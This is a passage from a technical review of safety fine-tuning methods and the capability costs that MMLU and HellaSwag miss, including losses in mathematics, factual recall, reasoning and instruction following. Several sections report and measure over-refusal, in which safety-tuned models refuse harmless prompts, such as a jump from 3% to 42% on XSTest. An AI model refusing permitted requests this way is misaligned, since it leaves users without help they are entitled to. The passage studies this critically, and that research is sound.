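| General data (Sun and colleagues) | Full recovery for Llama after DPO; further losses after SFT | 2% to 56% of the gain on StrongReject kept | 125% more time than plain SFT |
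| Weight averaging (Sun and colleagues) | Within about 1 point of the original | 28% to 62% of the gain on StrongReject kept | Almost none |
| LoRA (Sun and colleagues) | Smaller loss for Llama after DPO; losses of 9 to 10 points after SFT followed by DPO | At least 75% of the gain on StrongReject kept | None |
| KL penalty (Niu and colleagues) | General ability mostly kept; no exact MMLU scores | Much of the gain lost | 34% to 37% more time per step |
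| Gradient projection (Sun and colleagues) | Full recovery for Llama after DPO; no clear effect elsewhere | At least 71% of the gain on StrongReject kept | 61% more time than plain SFT |
| Null-space projection (Niu and colleagues) | Within 0.2 points of the original | Large gains in one study; no gain for three of four models in another | 5% to 8% more time per step |
| SafeSteer (Li and colleagues) | Losses of at most 0.6 points | Clear gains for Qwen, smaller ones for Llama | Short run with 100 prompts |
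| Safety pretraining (Maini and colleagues) | Close to guessing with or without it | Attack success of 8.4% instead of 38.8% after further training | Rewriting the data and a full pretraining run |
| Alignment pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | Losses of 2 to 6 points | Bad choices in 9% of scenarios instead of 45% | A full pretraining run, or a short late stage |

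## What costs do MMLU and HellaSwag miss?

Researchers judged most of these remedies by MMLU and a set of harmful prompts, so they could easily have overlooked a cost that neither measures. Scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following and factual recall sometimes fall much further than MMLU scores in the same training run. Over-refusal can also increase without visibly affecting MMLU or HellaSwag scores.

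### Larger losses in the same runs

Niu and colleagues compared their own method with eight existing ones. W-DOOR made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much safer and lowered its MMLU score by only 1.5 points, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.9 points. The two resulting models did far worse on most of the other tests. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Task | Before | After W-DOOR | After Safe RLHF |
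|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers | 71.71 | 70.25 | 70.77 |
| SuperGPQA | Choose an answer to a graduate-level question | 27.72 | 18.58 | 18.67 |
| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics problem | 81.65 | 57.85 | 75.28 |
| MATH | Solve a competition problem | 74.80 | 37.15 | 44.63 |
| LiveCodeBench | Write a working program | 24.07 | 22.23 | 21.84 |
| AlpacaEval | Write a better answer than the older model Alpaca-7B | 94.35 | 75.96 | 57.02 |

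W-DOOR lowered the model's GSM8K score by 23.8 points and halved its MATH score, but its MMLU score barely fell.

Part of the loss on GSM8K may come from the format of the answers. Niu and colleagues gave credit only for strict matches with the answer key, and Singh found that GSM8K scores can depend heavily on the matching rule. But the model wrote out its MMLU answers too, so the gap between the two tests isn't simply due to scoring written answers on one and letter probabilities on the other.

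Sun and colleagues found similar gaps with DPO. Llama lost 4.9 points on MMLU and 26 on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The model followed the instructions in 141 fewer prompts.

On SimpleQA, Llama's score fell from 1.90% to 0.25%. The drop is only a few percentage points because the test's 4,326 factual questions are very hard for a model of this size, but Llama went from about 82 correct answers to 11, and chance can't explain the difference. Qwen is an even clearer example of a loss that MMLU misses, because DPO barely changed its MMLU score, from 73.5% to 73.4%, but cut its correct SimpleQA answers from about 144 to 68.

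Many of these facts may still be stored in the models. SimpleQA gives no credit for a refusal or an "I don't know", and safety tuning turned many correct answers into refusals on TriviaQA, a similar test. A user who asks a factual question doesn't get the answer, whether the model lacks the fact or refuses to give it.

### Why multiple-choice scores hold up better

An MMLU question lists the right answer, and the model only has to rank it above three wrong ones. On SimpleQA the model has to produce the answer itself, and it could instead give any wrong answer or refuse. Training can make the right answer much less likely and still leave it ranked above the three wrong options on MMLU.

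A mathematics problem also takes several steps, so small drops in accuracy per step compound. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and one wrong step spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves $0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$ of such problems. If its accuracy per step falls to 94.7%, it solves 58%. The same drop that lowers its score by 3.3 points on single-step questions lowers it by 24 points on ten-step problems, about what Qwen lost on GSM8K.

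Real models sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so this is only a rough approximation. It also doesn't explain the LiveCodeBench results, where Qwen lost less than 2 points even though a program has many steps too. Perhaps W-DOOR changed how the model writes out its mathematics more than how well it reasons, but we can't tell from the published scores.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can also fall sharply. Qwen lost a third of its score on SuperGPQA, which is multiple-choice. Its questions are harder than those in MMLU and HellaSwag, and most offer more than four options, so a smaller loss of ability can lower the score.

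### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives safety training more to disturb. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage on s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen model on worked solutions. That training had raised the model's scores but made it much less safe.

Huang and colleagues then used SFT to train every parameter on 1,000 harmful questions, going through them five times, with two kinds of answers. DirectRefusal, a dataset they made, gives the same short reasoning for every question, followed by a refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier paper, has long reasoning written for each question. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered with harmful content. All figures are percentages.

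| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH500 contain competition math problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight GPUs, lowered the model's average score on these benchmarks by 31 points, more than it had gained from learning to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered the average by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the safety test questions.

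The GPQA score fell by 23 points, even though GPQA is a multiple-choice test. A reasoning model gets many of these questions right by working through them first, and training on DirectRefusal taught the model to think briefly and in fixed words. The simplest explanation is that it stopped working through the questions. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't run MMLU, so nobody knows whether the MMLU score would have fallen too.

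Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results on two other models support this less clearly. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain answers, so they resembled its own output.

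Later work has mostly tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides these attempts into those that improve the safety data and those that change the training method, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. This seems to conflict with the DirectRefusal result, unless the harm there came from the fixed wording rather than the length. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that remedies have reduced the loss, though a slight one remains.

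Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *SAVeR²* that they have eliminated it. They first use SFT on 100 prompts to teach the model to consider whether a request is harmful before it answers. They then apply reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful prompts and ordinary reasoning problems. A program checks the answers to math and code problems. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether any of the text is harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the refusal offers something useful.

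The method also projects gradients, but only when they conflict. If $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_r$ the reasoning gradient, training replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

In the earlier two-parameter example, the general gradient is $(1, 0)$. A safety gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ conflicts with it, so it becomes $(0, 0.8)$, as before. A safety gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ would help general ability, so this version leaves it unchanged, whereas the projection in the last section would have removed the helpful part.

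On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Individual test scores changed more, with MMLU rising by 1.8 points and LiveCodeBench falling from 39.8% to 33.7%. The LiveCodeBench scores are multiples of 1/166, so the fall probably amounts to ten problems and could be due to chance. In the 14-billion-parameter version, MMLU instead fell by 3.1 points and LiveCodeBench rose by 1.2. These results don't show that the losses were eliminated, but the losses are far smaller than those from DirectRefusal.

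### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 similar prompts that are harmful. A harmless prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A judge, usually another language model, labels each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses fully or in part.

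Papers report results from different halves of XSTest under the same name. Sun and colleagues, for example, report only how often models refuse the harmful prompts, so a higher number is better.

HellaSwag and the usual version of MMLU can't measure over-refusal because they compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, which gives it no chance to refuse. When a model writes out its MMLU answers, refusals can lower its score, but only slightly, because few exam questions look dangerous. Suppose 2% of the questions look dangerous, and the model would get 70% of these right but now refuses half of them. Its MMLU score falls by $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.007$, or 0.7 percentage points, which is barely more than noise. A user who often asks about such subjects would notice a much bigger change.

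In SAVeR², for example, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 3% of the harmless XSTest prompts before safety training and 42% afterwards. Sun, Liu and colleagues then added harmless but dangerous-looking prompts to the training data, which brought the rate down to 10%. On two other sets of harmless prompts, this second version still refused 18% and 39%, up from 3% and 8% before safety training. The safety scores in the paper's tables show that the general-ability results, including the 1.8-point rise in MMLU, belong to the version trained without the added prompts, which refused 42% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

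A low over-refusal rate can mislead too. After Barmina and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to refuse like a crisis counselor, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 13.2% to 3.6%. They correctly take this as evidence that the model wasn't simply refusing everything. But refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 59% to 17%. The model had become more compliant with both kinds of prompt and worse at telling them apart, with the gap between its two refusal rates shrinking from 46 points to 13. Using their long safety prompt without any training raised refusals of harmful prompts to 78.5% and over-refusal to 24%.

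### Apologies and explanations

Some over-refusal comes from the wording of the refusals in the training data. Most have two parts, a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separated the two by training four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests.

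| Safety answers in training | XSTest, harmless prompts | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then explanation | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock phrase only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Dropping the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, but it also led to a few more harmful answers. Moving the phrase to the end of the answer raised compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 60%.

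The main problem may be the fixed opening rather than the apology itself. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, compliance fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. A model seems to learn to link a fixed opening with alarming words in the prompt and then give less weight to the rest of the prompt. In another experiment, they added the stock phrase only to answers to prompts containing one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed much the same for "drug", "kill" and "steal".

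Neither multiple-choice test would have revealed any of this. Llama scored 53.5% on HellaSwag with the stock phrase and 53.4% without it. On MMLU, dropping the phrase lowered Llama's score by 5.8 points but raised Mistral-7B's by 4.3, even though both models became less prone to over-refusal. The choice of questions can't explain MMLU differences this large. They probably come from chance differences between training runs or, because Kim and Kim scored written answers by exact match, from how well each model kept to the answer format.

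Answers without a stock phrase can also be misclassified. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a version of another over-refusal test, detects refusals by looking for typical phrases, so a model that declines by explaining why counterfeiting is illegal could be counted as complying. Kim and Kim avoided this by having a large language model judge each reply.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* collects results for 81 models and marks XSTest as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The test can still measure how a round of training changed one model, as the jump from 3% to 42% shows.

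On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which combines both kinds of error in one number. The index draws on five evaluations, one of them based on OR-Bench. It is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without a separate safety filter, so these models' results reflect the refusals they have learned.

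A score of this kind clearly ranks the original model above the tuned one on Barmina and colleagues' XSTest results. If refusals count twice as much as compliance (an invented weight), the original model scores $(2 \times 59.0 + 86.8)/3 \approx 68$ and the tuned one $(2 \times 17.0 + 96.4)/3 \approx 43$. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. It also doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning, so it would complement MMLU, not replace it.

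### Harder tests

Many recent safety papers have moved to harder tests of general ability. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with up to ten answer options and more questions that need reasoning; GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA; and MATH500.

PolicyAlign trains a model directly from a written safety policy. GPT-5.4 is given the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The model answers each request without the policy. A slowly updated copy of the model, which is given the policy, acts as the teacher, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token. Because the model trains on its own answers, its style elsewhere should change little. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same models with other methods, including SFT on written safe answers and the null-space projection of Niu and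 colleagues. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 26.3 | 53.4 | 94.4 | 31.5 |
| SFT | 46.0 | 27.8 | 40.4 | 81.6 | 8.0 |
| Null-space projection | 50.9 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 84.8 | 8.2 |
| PolicyAlign | 51.3 | 28.3 | 54.2 | 88.8 | 7.0 |

SFT lowered MATH500 by 13 points and MMLU-Pro by nearly 6. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 7.6 and 6.0 points on the same tests. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, SFT on refusals lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the original MMLU by only 1.5 points. The two teams trained on different data, so the harder test may not be the only reason for the larger loss. Wu and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so a model that had started to write longer solutions would have lost points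 for that alone.

A harder test isn't always more sensitive to lost capability. Qwen scored 26.3% on GPQA before any training, about what guessing would give, so its score had almost no room to fall. It even answered three more GPQA questions correctly after the SFT that greatly lowered its MATH500 score.

These results also bear on two remedies from earlier papers. Wu and colleagues are a third team to test null-space projection, and they got a large gain in safety with little loss of general ability. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell by almost 10 points, and Niu and colleagues had not measured this effect. *AlphaAlign* reported no loss of knowledge and some gains in mathematics, but here its method lowered scores by 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.8 on MATH500.

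PolicyAlign preserved the model's scores on all three tests of ability but made it refuse 14 more of the 250 harmless prompts. Over-refusal therefore needs a separate test, even when ability is measured with harder exams.

Tests close to the subject of the safety training can reveal losses that barely change a broad average. When Wu and colleagues used a medical safety policy, SFT lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 58.9% to 46.0%, while PolicyAlign lowered it to 57.3%. If medicine makes up about 8% of MMLU and scores in other subjects stayed the same, a 13-point loss in medicine would lower the overall score by only about one point.

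### Why keep the older tests?

The newer tests have weaknesses too, and the worst is their small size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a model that solves 40% of them has a standard error of 9 points. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error at 50% is 3.6 points. A full run of MMLU has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it can detect losses that would be too small to distinguish from noise on the other two.

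MMLU also identified the most damaging methods in Niu and colleagues' experiment, even though it understated the damage. Only W-DOOR and Safe RLHF lowered Qwen's MMLU score by more than half a point, and only those two lowered its GSM8K score by more than 2 points. For Llama, the five methods that lowered MMLU by at least 3 points each lowered GSM8K by 11 or more, and none of the other four lowered it by as much as 5. A developer who ran harder tests whenever a full run of MMLU showed a half-point drop would have found every serious loss in mathematics, but would have missed the SimpleQA answers Qwen lost after DPO.

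Severe damage does show up in MMLU scores. When Sun and colleagues combined LoRA with SFT and then DPO, Llama stopped following most instructions, and its MMLU score fell by almost 10 points.

The compute a test takes matters to anyone who tests a model many times during training. Scoring an MMLU question by the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters takes one pass through the model and no judge. By comparison, a reasoning model may write thousands of words for one competition problem, and XSTest requires a second model to read every reply. Letter probabilities also help show whether a model has lost knowledge or is withholding answers.

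The ability to compare models is a weaker reason to use MMLU than it looks. Sun, Liu and colleagues used MMLU to compare the general ability of their largest model, a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with that of closed models. Their model scored 85.3% after safety training, down from 86.6%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 85.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.5%. Gaps this small mean little between models tested under different settings, since two teams got scores 1.8 points apart for the same release of Qwen. The model's 1.3-point drop from its own starting score is more informative.

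The case for HellaSwag is weaker. Its scores stayed flat when Barmina and colleagues' model lost 4.2 points on MMLU, and again when Kim and Kim's changes to the refusals nearly doubled compliance with harmless prompts. HellaSwag takes little compute to run, and a model that had become much worse at ordinary English would do badly on it, but refusal tuning seldom does that kind of damage.
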